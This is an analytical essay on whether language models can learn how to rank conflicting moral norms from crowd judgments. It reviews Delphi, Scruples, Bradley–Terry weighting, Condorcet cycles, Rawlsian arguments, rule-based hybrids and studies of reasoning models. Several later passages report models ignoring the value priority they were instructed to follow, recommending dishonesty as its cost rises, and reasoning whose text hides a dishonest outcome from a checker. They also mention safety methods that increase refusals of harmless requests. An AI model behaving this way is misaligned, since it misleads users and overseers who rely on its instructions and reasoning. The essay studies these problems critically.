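The tests of Delphi itself are the most direct evidence. They show that its verdicts can contradict each other, but they don't measure how often paraphrasing an everyday act flips the verdict. The low flip rates for newer models can't substitute for that measurement, because those models are much more capable than Delphi and were trained differently, and the clinical cases are far longer than the descriptions Delphi usually judges.

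A more relevant comparison is between Llama and Centaur, which is the same Llama model after further training on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. The extra training barely changed the model's reaction to the edited sentences, with an average shift of 1.25 for Centaur and 1.18 for Llama. Most of the human responses were presumably not moral judgments, so the result may not hold for training on a million labels about right and wrong. But it is a reason to doubt that training on more human answers is enough to teach a model which words matter.

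Delphi sometimes reacts correctly to a tiny edit. Jiang and colleagues report that it calls throwing a metal ball "dangerous" and throwing a meat ball "rude". But they chose that example themselves, and Delphi could have learned what people say about food fights without learning to notice small changes in general. Schröder and colleagues' sentences are about as short as Delphi's training items, so the same test would work on Delphi with almost no changes.

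## Can priorities among norms be inferred from crowd judgments?

Suppose most workers agree that lying to spare someone's feelings is okay. In the case they imagined, they judged the other person's feelings more important than honesty. The label doesn't show how much more important, or whether feelings usually outweigh honesty.

A small calculation shows how little one label settles. Let h be the weight a worker gives to honesty and k the weight the same worker gives to kindness. If a lie does d units of damage to trust and saves the listener f units of pain, the worker accepts it when

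k × f > h × d

Suppose a lie about a haircut has d = 1 and f = 2, and a lie about a medical diagnosis has d = 10 and f = 4. If a worker judges the first lie "okay" and the second "wrong", then k is more than 0.5h (from the first verdict) and less than 2.5h (from the second). The worker could think honesty nearly twice as important as kindness, or kindness more than twice as important as honesty. Labels for other lies would narrow the range, but none of these datasets records d or f, so researchers would have to guess them.

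A verdict of "okay" on a white lie told out of kindness is also consistent with a fixed ranking that always puts feelings first, or with the view that white lies aren't wrong at all, in which case kindness had nothing to outweigh. Priorities are even harder to infer from the rule lists of Social Chemistry 101, because they contain competing norms but no verdict on the whole case.

### Choosing the worse of two acts

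Comparisons between two acts are better evidence of priorities among norms than verdicts on single acts. In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected comparisons because norms differ in importance. For example, saying "thank you" is good, but not harming others is imperative. They took short descriptions of acts from the titles of posts on r/AmITheAsshole and paired them at random. For each pair, five Mechanical Turk workers chose the less ethical act. In one case, all five thought it was worse to tell a mother and grandmother to try to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

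The paper reports 10,000 pairs, though the Commonsense Norm Bank includes nearly three times as many. The researchers screened workers before accepting them, using a program that estimates reliability from how well workers agree with one another. This keeps out people who click at random but may also exclude careful people with unusual moral views.

Scruples also contains 32,766 full stories from the same forum, with 626,714 votes on who was in the wrong. In one story, the narrator tells a door-to-door salesman "Sorry, not interested" and closes the door before he can speak. A friend thinks this was rude, but the narrator thinks it saved time for both the narrator and the salesman. All seven voters blamed the salesman.

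The table gives macro F1 scores for methods of predicting the answers, including RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on each task.

| Method | Pairs of acts | Full stories |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 0.342 | 0.161 |
| Counting words and short phrases | 0.643 | 0.192 |
| Best RoBERTa setup for the pairs | 0.783 | 0.302 |
| People | 0.804 | 0.490 |
| Best possible | 0.846 | 0.707 |

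The "best possible" score is what a hypothetical predictor would get if it were given the share of people who would choose each answer, but not who happened to vote. This score is below 1 because people disagree.

RoBERTa nearly matched people on the pairs and did far worse on the stories. Lourie and colleagues suggest that it had learned the basic ethical judgments and had trouble mainly with following complex narratives. That is plausible, but a story can also contain conflicting considerations, and comparing isolated acts does little to train a model to weigh them. The scores for pairs and stories also aren't strictly comparable, because a pair has two possible answers and a story has five.

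For studying norm conflicts, the main weakness of the pairs is that the researchers drew them at random, so they rarely contain two acts that someone would have to choose between. A random pair might combine hushing a toddler with garnishing a roommate's eggs. A more useful pair would be breaking a promise to a friend and leaving an injured stranger by the road, since someone might have to do one to avoid the other.

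The pairs show that workers didn't rank acts by type alone. In the training set, 180 acts had "lying" as their main verb. Workers judged the lie worse than the act it was paired with 132 times and better 48 times, depending on the lie and the other act.

### Turning votes into weights

With enough comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model can turn votes into weights. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. It gives every act i a number wᵢ, here standing for how bad the act is, and assumes that

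P(people judge i worse than j) = exp(wᵢ) / (exp(wᵢ) + exp(wⱼ))

The odds of a choice are the probability of making it divided by the probability of not making it. Under this model, the logarithm of the odds is simply the difference between the two weights:

log-odds = wᵢ − wⱼ

The size of the vote therefore matters a great deal, and a majority label throws it away.

| Vote on whether the first act is worse | Majority label | Log-odds |
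|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | First act | 0.04 |
| 80 to 20 | First act | 1.39 |
| 99 to 1 | First act | 4.60 |

On a log-odds scale, a 51 to 49 split among annotators over which of two acts is worse means the acts are almost equally bad, while a 99 to 1 split means the difference in weight is more than a hundred times as large. But a model trained on majority labels receives the same answer for both pairs.

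The weights also allow indirect comparisons. If 80% of people judge A worse than B, and 80% judge B worse than C, each comparison has log-odds of 1.39, so the log-odds for A against C should be about 2.8. That predicts that 94% of people will judge A worse than C, which researchers can check by asking them.

Five votes per pair are too few to estimate such weights well. If 60% of all workers would call the first act worse, a random sample of five would still produce a majority for the second act 32% of the time. If all five agree, the estimated log-odds are infinite.

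Lourie and colleagues did use the whole vote when they trained their best model on the pairs. When an ordinary classifier gives an act a probability of 0.5, it could mean that people would split evenly, or that they would all agree on an answer the classifier can't identify. Their version outputs two positive numbers, a and b. The predicted share of people choosing the first act is a/(a + b), and a larger total means a more confident prediction. The outputs (1, 1) and (50, 50) both predict an even split, but only (50, 50) does so confidently. On the pairs, this reduced RoBERTa's prediction error from 0.577 to 0.566, about a seventh of the way to the best possible figure of 0.498.

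A deeper problem with reading the log-odds as moral weight is that they can be large when the moral difference is tiny. Nearly everyone would agree that arriving eleven minutes late is worse than arriving ten minutes late, so the log-odds would be enormous, but the extra minute hardly matters. The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as random variation around weights that everyone shares, so it can't distinguish a large moral difference from a tiny one that everybody notices. Using it to settle conflicts between norms would give too much weight to whatever people find easy to compare.

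### When no ranking fits the majority

Majority labels can also fail to produce any ranking, even when every worker is consistent. Suppose three workers rank honesty, kindness and loyalty as follows:

| Worker | Most important | In the middle | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Honesty | Kindness | Loyalty |
| B | Kindness | Loyalty | Honesty |
| C | Loyalty | Honesty | Kindness |

Of three workers, A and C put honesty above kindness, A and B put kindness above loyalty, and B and C put loyalty above honesty. Each of these rankings has a two-to-one majority, so the majority's priorities form a cycle.

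No ranking or set of weights fits these three labels, because honesty would have to weigh more than itself. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox. Hiring more workers won't help if they divide equally among the same three rankings.

The Bradley–Terry model would give all three norms the same weight and predict an even vote on every pair. That is a reasonable summary of the crowd, but it does not describe any individual worker, since each ranks the norms in a definite order. A model trained on the majority labels could learn all three labels, and its priorities would then form a cycle.

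The pairs in Scruples can't show how often this happens with real moral judgments about three acts. Scruples matched the acts in two rounds, and each act appears in at most one pair per round. Comparing three acts with one another takes three pairs, and any two of those pairs share an act, so the comparison would need three rounds.

The paradox may help explain some contradictions in Delphi's verdicts. Fraser and colleagues expected that averaging different workers' judgments would make Delphi's principles inconsistent in places. But nobody has traced any of these contradictions to this cause, and Delphi's trouble with words such as "never" and "may" is a simpler explanation for some of them.

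### Whose priorities would a model learn?

Even if a crowd's votes fit a single ranking of norms, that ranking would reflect only the crowd's own priorities. Fraser and colleagues could establish little about the workers behind Scruples and ETHICS except that they came from Mechanical Turk. The workers reported for the other sources of the Commonsense Norm Bank were much like US Mechanical Turk workers in general, who are disproportionately young, white and well educated. Surveys also find that Democrats and liberals are overrepresented on Mechanical Turk, but none of Delphi's sources recorded its workers' politics.

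The first Delphi paper nevertheless described its norms, data and perspectives as diverse. *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a response to that paper, counted 16 uses of the word but found no evidence of varied backgrounds or moral views. It also pointed out that the Reddit users who supplied many of the situations are younger and more often male than the population. This matters because those users chose which conflicts the workers would think about. In their 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues conceded that the workers were a narrow group, but did not record the age or gender of the people who rated Delphi's answers.

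Fraser and colleagues' moral questionnaires, which they adapted from three that psychologists use with people, give some idea of which principles Delphi had learned.

| What the questionnaire covers | Delphi's results | People with similar results |
|---|---|---|
| Personal autonomy, community and divinity | Autonomy first, then divinity, then community | Americans, especially younger ones |
| Five moral foundations | Care and fairness above authority, purity and loyalty, with loyalty last | Liberals and better-educated people |
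| Utilitarian principles | Full agreement that everyone's welfare counts equally, and none that harming some people for a greater good is acceptable | Democrats |

Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's morality resembles that of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, the kind of people who supplied most of its labels. The match suggests that the labels shaped Delphi's judgments but doesn't prove it, because Delphi had already been trained on a great deal of internet text, which could lean the same way. A stronger test would be to train the same model on labels from older or more conservative workers and see whether its judgments changed.

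The scoring also makes loyalty and authority hard to interpret. At first, Delphi agreed with every statement in one half of the foundations questionnaire, so the researchers measured how consistently it rejected milder opposing statements, such as "Sometimes I am not proud of my country's history", which a patriot might well accept.

A questionnaire score doesn't establish which norm a person would put first when two conflict. Someone may generally care more about kindness than loyalty and still refuse to testify against a brother. Delphi's verdict on the switch version of the trolley problem went against its questionnaire answers.

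Abortion shows how a majority label can hide the view of a large minority. According to press reports, an early version of Delphi answered "It's murder" to "Aborting a baby". Version 1.0.4 answered "It's acceptable". In a 2021 Pew Research Center poll, 59% of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% thought it should be illegal. The poll asked about the law, and some people think abortion is wrong but should be legal. Still, a moral split of that size would have log-odds of about 0.4, and neither of Delphi's answers reflects such a division.

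### Do models' own choices show stable priorities?

A model might have formed a clear set of priorities even if the crowd's labels don't contain one. Researchers could try to infer these priorities from the model's choices, but this works only if different ways of asking lead to the same priorities.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, compared several ways of asking models about values. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on ten values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work. Each model rated 40 general statements, then answered questions about concrete conflicts, such as a plan for total surveillance to prevent terrorism, which sets security against self-direction. GPT-4o scored how strongly each answer expressed a value.

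In all ten models, tradition and benevolence (concern for people one is close to) counted for more in the conflicts than on the questionnaire. Conformity and power counted for less in nine models, and concern for all people and nature counted for less in eight. On average across the values, 7.8 of the ten models moved in the same direction, compared with about 6.2 if each model had moved up or down at random.

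The priorities also changed when the prompt demanded an immediate choice and ruled out compromise, with security rising and pleasure falling in all ten models. Some of this change may reflect the loss of compromise answers, which usually give both sides some weight. One model scored all the conflict answers, so its scoring tendencies may also have affected the results, although its scores correlated with those of three human raters about as well as the raters' scores did with each other.

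Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to argue as a person on one side of each conflict, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest when the model argued for it, lower when the model had no assigned side, and lowest when it argued for the opposing side. This is weaker evidence of unstable priorities than the change between the questionnaire and the conflicts. A lawyer can argue for a client without changing their mind, but in both the questionnaire and the conflicts the models were supposed to give their own view.

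Models' choices also tend to be too uniform to show how closely people balance two norms. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' and people's judgments of real dilemmas. The models' judgments matched people's well when people agreed, but didn't reproduce the range of views when people were divided. Prompting the models to consider a wider range of values narrowed the gap substantially.

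*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found the same tendency in dilemmas about which patient should receive a transplant, where models usually settled on a single recommendation even when people persistently disagreed. Suppose people split 60 to 40 between two patients, and a model chooses the more popular one in 99 runs out of 100. The log-odds of choosing that patient are 0.41 for the people and 4.60 for the model, so weights inferred from the model would greatly exaggerate how much more people think that patient's claim counts.

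One objection to comparing a single model with a crowd is that a single person would also answer consistently. The kidney study responds that a deployed model may face the same kind of case repeatedly, so the spread of its answers matters even though nobody expects one person's answers to vary. This is a good reason for a model to report disagreement, but a less convincing reason for its recommendations to vary, since choosing patients in proportion to public opinion would make each patient's chances depend partly on luck.

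Models' advice can differ more from people's where people agree more with each other. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, compared advice from four mostly small models with the top comments on 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice. On 153 posts, at least 70% of the longer, upvoted comments contained language about leaving the partner. On a word-count measure of how far the advice favoured leaving, the top comments on these posts scored 0.87 and the models scored 0.34 to 0.57. The gap widened as the researcher required more agreement among commenters.

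Part of that widening comes from the design, since selecting posts where people write about leaving is bound to raise the human score. The forum's votes also reward blunt advice, so its top comments are probably more extreme than most friends' advice. But the models often identified the same warning signs as the commenters and still recommended talking things over. They may have judged the partner's behaviour just as harshly but given more weight to caution when offering advice. If so, priorities inferred from a model's verdicts would not predict its advice.

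Models do much better at listing the relevant considerations. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had models write checklists of what a good analysis of a dilemma should cover, then compared them with checklists written by philosophers. On 100 dilemmas, three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points. The same models' ordinary answers had scored 68% to 72%, so Zhu and Lazar argue that earlier tests underestimated the models.

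A far smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, covered 81.2%, so either listing considerations is fairly easy or the automated scoring was lenient. Either way, a complete checklist can include both the patient's wishes and the patient's safety without establishing which should prevail.

### Does a majority make a verdict right?

Researchers could solve some of these problems by recording the stakes, hiring a more representative crowd and keeping every vote. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that an average of moral judgments isn't correct just because it is the average, and better data wouldn't answer that objection.

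They contrast morality with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the true weight, which a scale could confirm. They argue that moral questions have no single answer that anyone can check in this way.

Someone who believes in moral facts may reject that contrast, but averaging judgments would still be an unreliable way to find those facts. Averaging cancels errors only when they point in different directions, as when some people guess too high and others too low. Talat and colleagues give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which a majority holds in some parts of Europe. Asking more people there would measure the prejudice more precisely without correcting it.

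This shows that majority support isn't enough to make a verdict right, though people's judgments can still be evidence. If nearly everyone thinks that a promise to meet for coffee gives way to a medical emergency, a theory that implies the opposite is probably mistaken. The evidence is weaker when people share a prejudice, have something to gain, or know very little about the case.

Talat and colleagues also reject Jiang and colleagues' claim that Delphi is purely descriptive. A moral judgment ranks some acts or outcomes as better than others, so a system's moral judgments are claims about what ought to happen. If the system reproduces the conflicting judgments that a survey of moral opinion should include, its verdicts contradict each other.

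When Delphi answers "It's wrong," that is a claim about the act, whereas "Most of these workers would call this wrong" is a claim about the workers, which a survey could prove false. Neither the intentions of Delphi's makers nor a notice on the website telling people not to use it for advice changes what the answer means.

A model can predict moral judgments without being normative, although Talat and colleagues argue that any model that predicts them is normative. For example, a model trained on Scruples can predict that people will split three to two over a pair of acts without recommending either one. Whether a model is normative depends largely on how people use its output. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, and other researchers used it to steer game-playing agents away from harmful actions. In those cases, predictions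 about a crowd served as a standard of conduct because they determined what a system did.

Reporting percentages instead of a single verdict would describe people's judgments more accurately, but it wouldn't settle how a machine should act. Fraser and colleagues ask what a machine should do if 70% of people think an act is right and 30% think it is wrong. They cite the Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars, in which most participants would rather have a car hit overweight people than athletes. That finding describes people's preferences, but hardly anyone would want a manufacturer to follow it.

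Finally, Talat and colleagues worry that automated verdicts cut off debate. Views on slavery and homosexuality changed because people challenged what the majority believed. Someone who disagrees with Delphi can't ask for its reasons, and the workers who supplied its labels have no say in how it combines them. The critics call this "populism without democracy". The complaint is fair for a system that gives advice or makes decisions, but weaker for a research tool whose data anyone can request and examine.

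### The argument from Rawls

Jiang and colleagues defend learning from a crowd by appealing to John Rawls. In 1951, Rawls proposed a "decision procedure for ethics" in which a philosopher would present many cases to many people and look for patterns in their judgments. The procedure was impractical at the time, but Jiang and colleagues argue that crowdsourcing and neural networks now make it possible on a large scale.

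The Delphi team adds that learning from many people's judgments reduces the influence of the researchers' own values, because nobody has to choose a set of principles in advance, but admits that it can't remove that influence entirely. The researchers still chose which datasets to combine, how to reduce five degrees of judgment to three, and which of Delphi's answers to correct after the public demo. The change in Delphi's verdict on abortion shows how much can depend on such choices.

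The comparison with Rawls's procedure is also loose. In the 1951 paper, Rawls asked for considered judgments from competent judges, made after careful inquiry into the facts and after the people involved had a chance to state their side. A worker who reads a one-line Reddit title can't investigate the facts or hear from the people involved. Rawls also hoped to find principles that explained the judgments and that people could then examine. Delphi's training produces 11 billion parameters, which can be used to predict many judgments but contain no explicit principle that anyone could accept or reject.

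Jiang and colleagues rely more heavily on Rawls's later work. By 1971, Rawls held that moral theory has to "work from both ends". When a principle and a judgment conflict, we may revise the principle if we are confident about the judgment, or give up the judgment if we have good reason to accept the principle. We continue until the two fit together, a state that Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

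This is a good answer to the worry about shared prejudice. A majority's hostility to Roma people conflicts with the principle that everyone deserves equal treatment, so the hostility should be rejected, however many people share it. But this answer defends a method that Delphi doesn't use, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. They present Delphi as a foundation for systems that would combine crowd judgments with principles.

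Such a system would still need a way to resolve conflicts between the principles. When someone kills a bear to save a child, for example, "do not kill" conflicts with "save life". Both principles are respectable, so there is no reason to discard either one. The system could use the crowd's judgment about the bear, but that judgment is what people disagree about. Otherwise, somebody has to rank or weight the principles by hand.

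## Can explicit rules settle conflicts the data leave open?

Jiang and colleagues tried to improve Delphi in two ways, both inspired by Rawls's idea that moral theory should work from principles as well as judgments. Delphi+ adds more crowd judgments on topics where Delphi did badly. A hybrid system adds handwritten moral rules and a procedure for handling contradictions between the rules and Delphi's verdicts.

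### More judgments on chosen topics

For Delphi+, the researchers selected 78,131 queries that people had typed into the public demo. About 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race, and 30,000 other social identities such as religion or nationality. The selection also included trade-offs, such as "mass genocide for greater good". At least three workers saw each query with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. The researchers trained Delphi+ on the resulting question-and-answer pairs, about 200,000 in total, together with the Commonsense Norm Bank.

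On the human-rights test, disagreements fell from 1.3% of the sentences (about 105) to 0.7% (about 57). With the wording "should have the right", they fell from 0.2% to 0.1%.

Jiang and colleagues say this approximates working from principles, because they chose the topics with social justice in mind. But the answers came from a crowd, so if the workers shared a prejudice, there was no principle to correct it by. The workers also started from Delphi's answer, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

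Delphi+ adds examples of norm conflicts but no new way to resolve them, and the human-rights test contains no conflicts. More examples from the demo may not be enough, since Delphi++ also had them and its judgments still largely failed to reflect the circumstances in Jin and colleagues' stories.

### Adding ten moral rules

The hybrid system takes its rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the moral system that most thoughtful people already use implicitly. Gert's ten rules include prohibitions on killing, causing pain, disabling people and deceiving them. Jiang and colleagues say they chose these rules to demonstrate the method, not to endorse Gert's theory, and that other rules could replace them.

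The system judges an act such as "shooting a bear to save your child" as follows:

1. GPT-3 writes paraphrases, such as "defending your child by shooting a bear". A parser splits the act into parts, here "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. Delphi gives a verdict on the act, each paraphrase and each part.
3. COMET, a language model trained on commonsense knowledge, generates likely facts about the act, such as that the person needed a gun. The system counts the morally important words in these facts, and the rules use the counts to produce verdicts of their own.
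4. The system links every pair of verdicts that contradict each other.
5. An optimiser chooses which verdicts to keep, and a majority vote among those gives the final answer.

In the paper's illustration, Delphi gives "negative" for the whole act and for shooting a bear, "neutral" for the paraphrase, and "positive" for saving the child. The researchers wrote several versions of each rule, and two versions of the rule against killing conflict in this case. The final verdict is "neutral", which the paper also calls "discretionary".

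One of the handwritten rules compares two norms. If the generated facts suggest protecting life more strongly than they suggest killing, the act is probably "neutral", because saving a life may justify killing. But the system measures strength by counting words, so the result depends on which phrases COMET generates as well as on how much is at stake.

### How the system chooses which verdicts to keep

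The optimiser looks for the set of verdicts with the highest score:

score = Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

The first sum covers all the verdicts, where xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps verdict i and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the verdict's weight. Delphi's verdicts on the act and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, while its verdicts on the act's parts and the verdicts from the rules have a weight of 1. The second sum covers the pairs of contradicting verdicts, where xᵢⱼ is 0 if the system keeps both verdicts and 1 otherwise.

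Dropping a verdict therefore subtracts its weight from the score but adds a point for each kept verdict it contradicts. A verdict from a rule is worth dropping if it contradicts at least two kept verdicts, and a verdict on the whole act is worth dropping if it contradicts at least four.

An example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose Delphi gives "neutral" for an act and for one paraphrase of it, while three rules give "negative". Each of the two "neutral" judgments contradicts each of the three "negative" ones, which makes six contradicting pairs.

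| Verdicts kept | Score with the paper's weights | Score if every weight is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi's two "neutral" verdicts | 6 + 6 = 12 | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| The rules' three "negative" verdicts | 3 + 6 = 9 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| All five | 9 + 0 = 9 | 5 + 0 = 5 |

With the paper's weights, the system keeps Delphi's verdicts and answers "neutral", but with equal weights it keeps the rules' verdicts and answers "negative" for the same act. The weights therefore determine which verdicts take priority, and Jiang and colleagues chose those weights because they worked well on development data (examples set aside for tuning the system).

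These weights are assigned to sources of verdicts rather than to norms. A verdict from the rule against killing counts as much as one from the rule against deceiving, and it has the same weight whether the act would kill one person or a thousand. The number of versions of each rule also matters, because each version adds a verdict. In the invented example, seven "negative" verdicts would outscore Delphi's two "neutral" ones by 21 to 20, so writing four more versions of the same rules could reverse the answer even though they add no new moral considerations.

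### What the hybrid gained and lost

The hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on a set of difficult, morally charged queries from the demo, and 2.0 points less accurate on a sample from the Commonsense Norm Bank. If fewer than about 35% of the questions people asked were like the difficult ones, the hybrid would make more mistakes than Delphi overall. It could still be preferable if the mistakes it avoided were about serious matters, such as genocide, and the ones it added were about minor matters, such as table manners.

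The scoring makes it hard to tell whether the hybrid handles norm conflicts better. The scoring merges "good" with "discretionary" and, for the difficult queries, counts the majority view of five annotators as correct even when they disagreed. Both choices hide information that matters most when two norms are closely matched.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from Gert's rules. Delphi's original verdict on "mass genocide for greater good" was "neutral", which the hybrid corrected to "negative". But Delphi had already given "negative" for two paraphrases and for "mass genocide" alone. Its other two verdicts were "neutral" and "positive" (for "achieve a greater good"), so a majority vote among the five would have corrected the mistake without any rules. Some of the overall gain may likewise come from asking Delphi the same question in several ways.

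The clearest benefit is that people can trace the answer. They can see which verdicts the system kept, which it dropped and which rule produced each one, then correct a faulty rule or change a weight. Delphi by itself doesn't allow this. However, the graph doesn't explain Delphi's own verdicts, which have the largest weights.

### Writing the priority down

A more direct approach is to tell a model which value comes first. Under Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, for example, a robot must obey people unless that would harm someone, and must protect itself unless that would break either of the other laws.

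Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* that language models have no single order of this kind. Their graph of a model's priorities has an arrow between two values when the model favours one over the other in a given context. The arrows can change with the context and can form a cycle, like the majority votes in Condorcet's paradox. The graph mainly describes the problem, but it fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models' priorities on a questionnaire changed in concrete conflicts. Tang and colleagues also think that philosophy cannot solve some dilemmas. If they are right, whoever writes a ranking for those cases is choosing the order rather than discovering it.

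Models don't always follow a written priority. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) wrote 379 requests that each put two values in tension. In one, a user wants to remove a wasp nest without professional help, which sets helpfulness against avoiding harm. They instructed the model which value to put first, and reversed the order in a second version. Another model then scored how well each reply preserved each value.

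The five small open models tested sometimes favoured the value that the instruction had put second. For three of the sixteen pairs of values, knowing which value the instruction put first was enough to predict most of these violations. A model that favoured the same value whatever the instruction was would produce this pattern.

Che and Wu could often predict a violation from a model's internal activity before the model began to reply. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these predictions scored 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for predictions based on the text of the request and instruction. These predictions could give a useful warning, but someone would still have to decide what the model should do next.

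Giving a model a moral theory may not make it consistent. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, had three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters apply one theory at a time, based on duties, consequences or character. Each model answered three versions of a dilemma, and AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic. Depending on the theory and the scenario, from almost none to 78% of the pairs of answers contradicted each other.

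The 78% figure is the worst case, and each scenario provides only three pairs of answers per model. The versions also raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the differences may have been justified. Still, a model that applied a theory reliably shouldn't contradict itself this often.

### The argument that models need to deliberate

Millière thinks the problem comes from how companies train assistants. Preference fine-tuning rewards suitable replies to particular kinds of request, which gives a model separate tendencies to be helpful, honest and harmless but no procedure for resolving conflicts between them. The wording of the request then determines which tendency is strongest. Millière calls this shallow alignment. People have quick reactions too, but they can stop, notice the conflict and consider how much each norm matters in that case, especially when they aren't rushed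 or overloaded.

On this account, a model that deliberates must meet four requirements:

1. It detects conflicts between norms, even in unfamiliar situations.
2. It accurately assesses how relevant and how strong each norm is in the circumstances.
3. It resolves the conflict by explicitly weighing the considerations.
4. It acts on the result.

The Delphi hybrid meets the fourth requirement because its answer follows directly from the calculation. It does badly on the second because it relies on fixed weights and word counts instead of assessing the stakes. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, have roughly the opposite problem. They can discuss the stakes at length, but Millière found that DeepSeek R1 could mention a safety concern in its reasoning and then give an answer that ignored it.

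One objection is that people can deliberate and still fall for manipulation that exploits norm conflicts. Millière replies that people mostly fall for it when they fail to deliberate, for instance under pressure, and that training helps them do better. The reply is plausible, but it would be more convincing with a test that gave people and models the same conflicts.

Another objection is that engineers could make models safer by changing their internal workings, without teaching them to deliberate. Millière answers that these methods depend on recognising familiar kinds of harmful content. They can fail when a competing norm disguises the harm, and they make models refuse more harmless requests.

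Zhu and Lazar are more optimistic about models' moral reasoning in general. Models covered most of the points on philosophers' checklists and added many of their own. On 100 dilemmas, points found only in the models' checklists outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' by more than two to one. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria violated the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

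This is good evidence that models do not overlook what matters in a dilemma, so it is relevant to Millière's first two requirements. It is weaker evidence on the fourth, because Zhu and Lazar find only partial support for the claim that models can recommend an action that fits their own weighing.

Millière suggests training models to reason about norms, and he considers OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" a promising start. The model first learns from examples whose reasoning refers to written safety policies. Reinforcement learning then rewards good reasoning, as scored by another model that has access to the policies. After this training, OpenAI's o1 gave fewer harmful answers and refused fewer legitimate requests, but it could still be manipulated. The method combines explicit rules with case-by-case judgment, as the Delphi hybrid was meant to, but the model can reason about the details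 of a case instead of relying on fixed weights. If the policies don't specify which norm takes priority, however, the model still has to get that ranking from another source.

### Does reasoning make verdicts more consistent?

Studies from 2026 suggest reasoning has a small and uneven effect on consistency. Madur turned the reasoning mode of five frontier models on and off for 100 moral scenarios. Reasoning changed 1% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model, and barely affected overall agreement between the models.

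On the 21 scenarios that had divided the models without reasoning, agreement rose from an average of 5.4 of the ten possible model pairs to 6.7 when the models reasoned. Some of this improvement would probably have happened anyway, because Madur picked these scenarios for their disagreement, and cases chosen for an extreme result tend to look less extreme when tested again. Similarly, four scenarios that had been unanimous gained a dissenting model.

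The results were more encouraging when details such as a person's race or nationality changed. Madur used ten cases with three versions each. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten cases without reasoning and on one with reasoning. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each improved from two inconsistent cases to one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at one. These numbers are tiny, and average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen.

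Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found less benefit in four older reasoning models. Changing only the way of asking changed 19.4% of their verdicts, not far below the 22% to 28% for ordinary models. Verdicts were less stable when the models rechecked their reasoning. They stayed the same under all three ways of asking in 38% of the cases where a model rechecked every time, compared with 76% where it never did. Different models tended to recheck the same cases, so rechecking probably isn't the cause. Difficult cases may lead to both rechecking and unstable verdicts.

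*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) studies situations where honesty has a cost. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and telling the truth would cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. Models tended to become less likely to recommend honesty as the cost rose, which suggests that they weigh honesty against its cost rather than follow a fixed ranking. Reasoning before answering made them more likely to recommend honesty, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect.

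This may not mean that they weighed the considerations better. Dishonest recommendations were also much easier to reverse by rewording the question or running it again. Yuan and colleagues suggest that reasoning, like rewording and rerunning, works partly by giving the model more chances to move to its more stable answer. If so, reasoning could make verdicts more uniform without making them more sensitive to the stakes.

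Yuan and colleagues also tested whether a model's decision can be predicted from its written reasoning. They removed the conclusion from samples of reasoning, half of which ended in an honest recommendation, and had Gemini 3 Flash predict the outcome. It correctly predicted about 97% of the honest recommendations and 53% of the dishonest ones. By these figures, Gemini was right about 95% of the time when it predicted dishonesty, so its predictions were more informative than Yuan and colleagues suggest when they call the 53% result no better than chance. But nearly half of the dishonest recommendations followed reasoning that seemed to lead to an honest one, so a person checking the reasoning could easily miss them.

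*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored models' explanations by stage of moral reasoning, where explanations at higher stages rest on general principles instead of rules or approval. The average scores for six dilemmas ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61. The paper concludes that the models were not adapting their reasoning to the problem. The scores don't establish this, because someone can appeal to general principles every time and still weigh them differently in each case. But the narrow range does mean that a principled explanation is poor evidence that the facts of the case decided the verdict.

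Madur found a similar gap between principles and verdicts. With reasoning turned on, models based their verdicts on a different stated moral theory in 9% to 19% of scenarios, and every model changed its stated theory more often than its verdict. When the stated theory changes but the verdict doesn't, the theory probably didn't settle the conflict.
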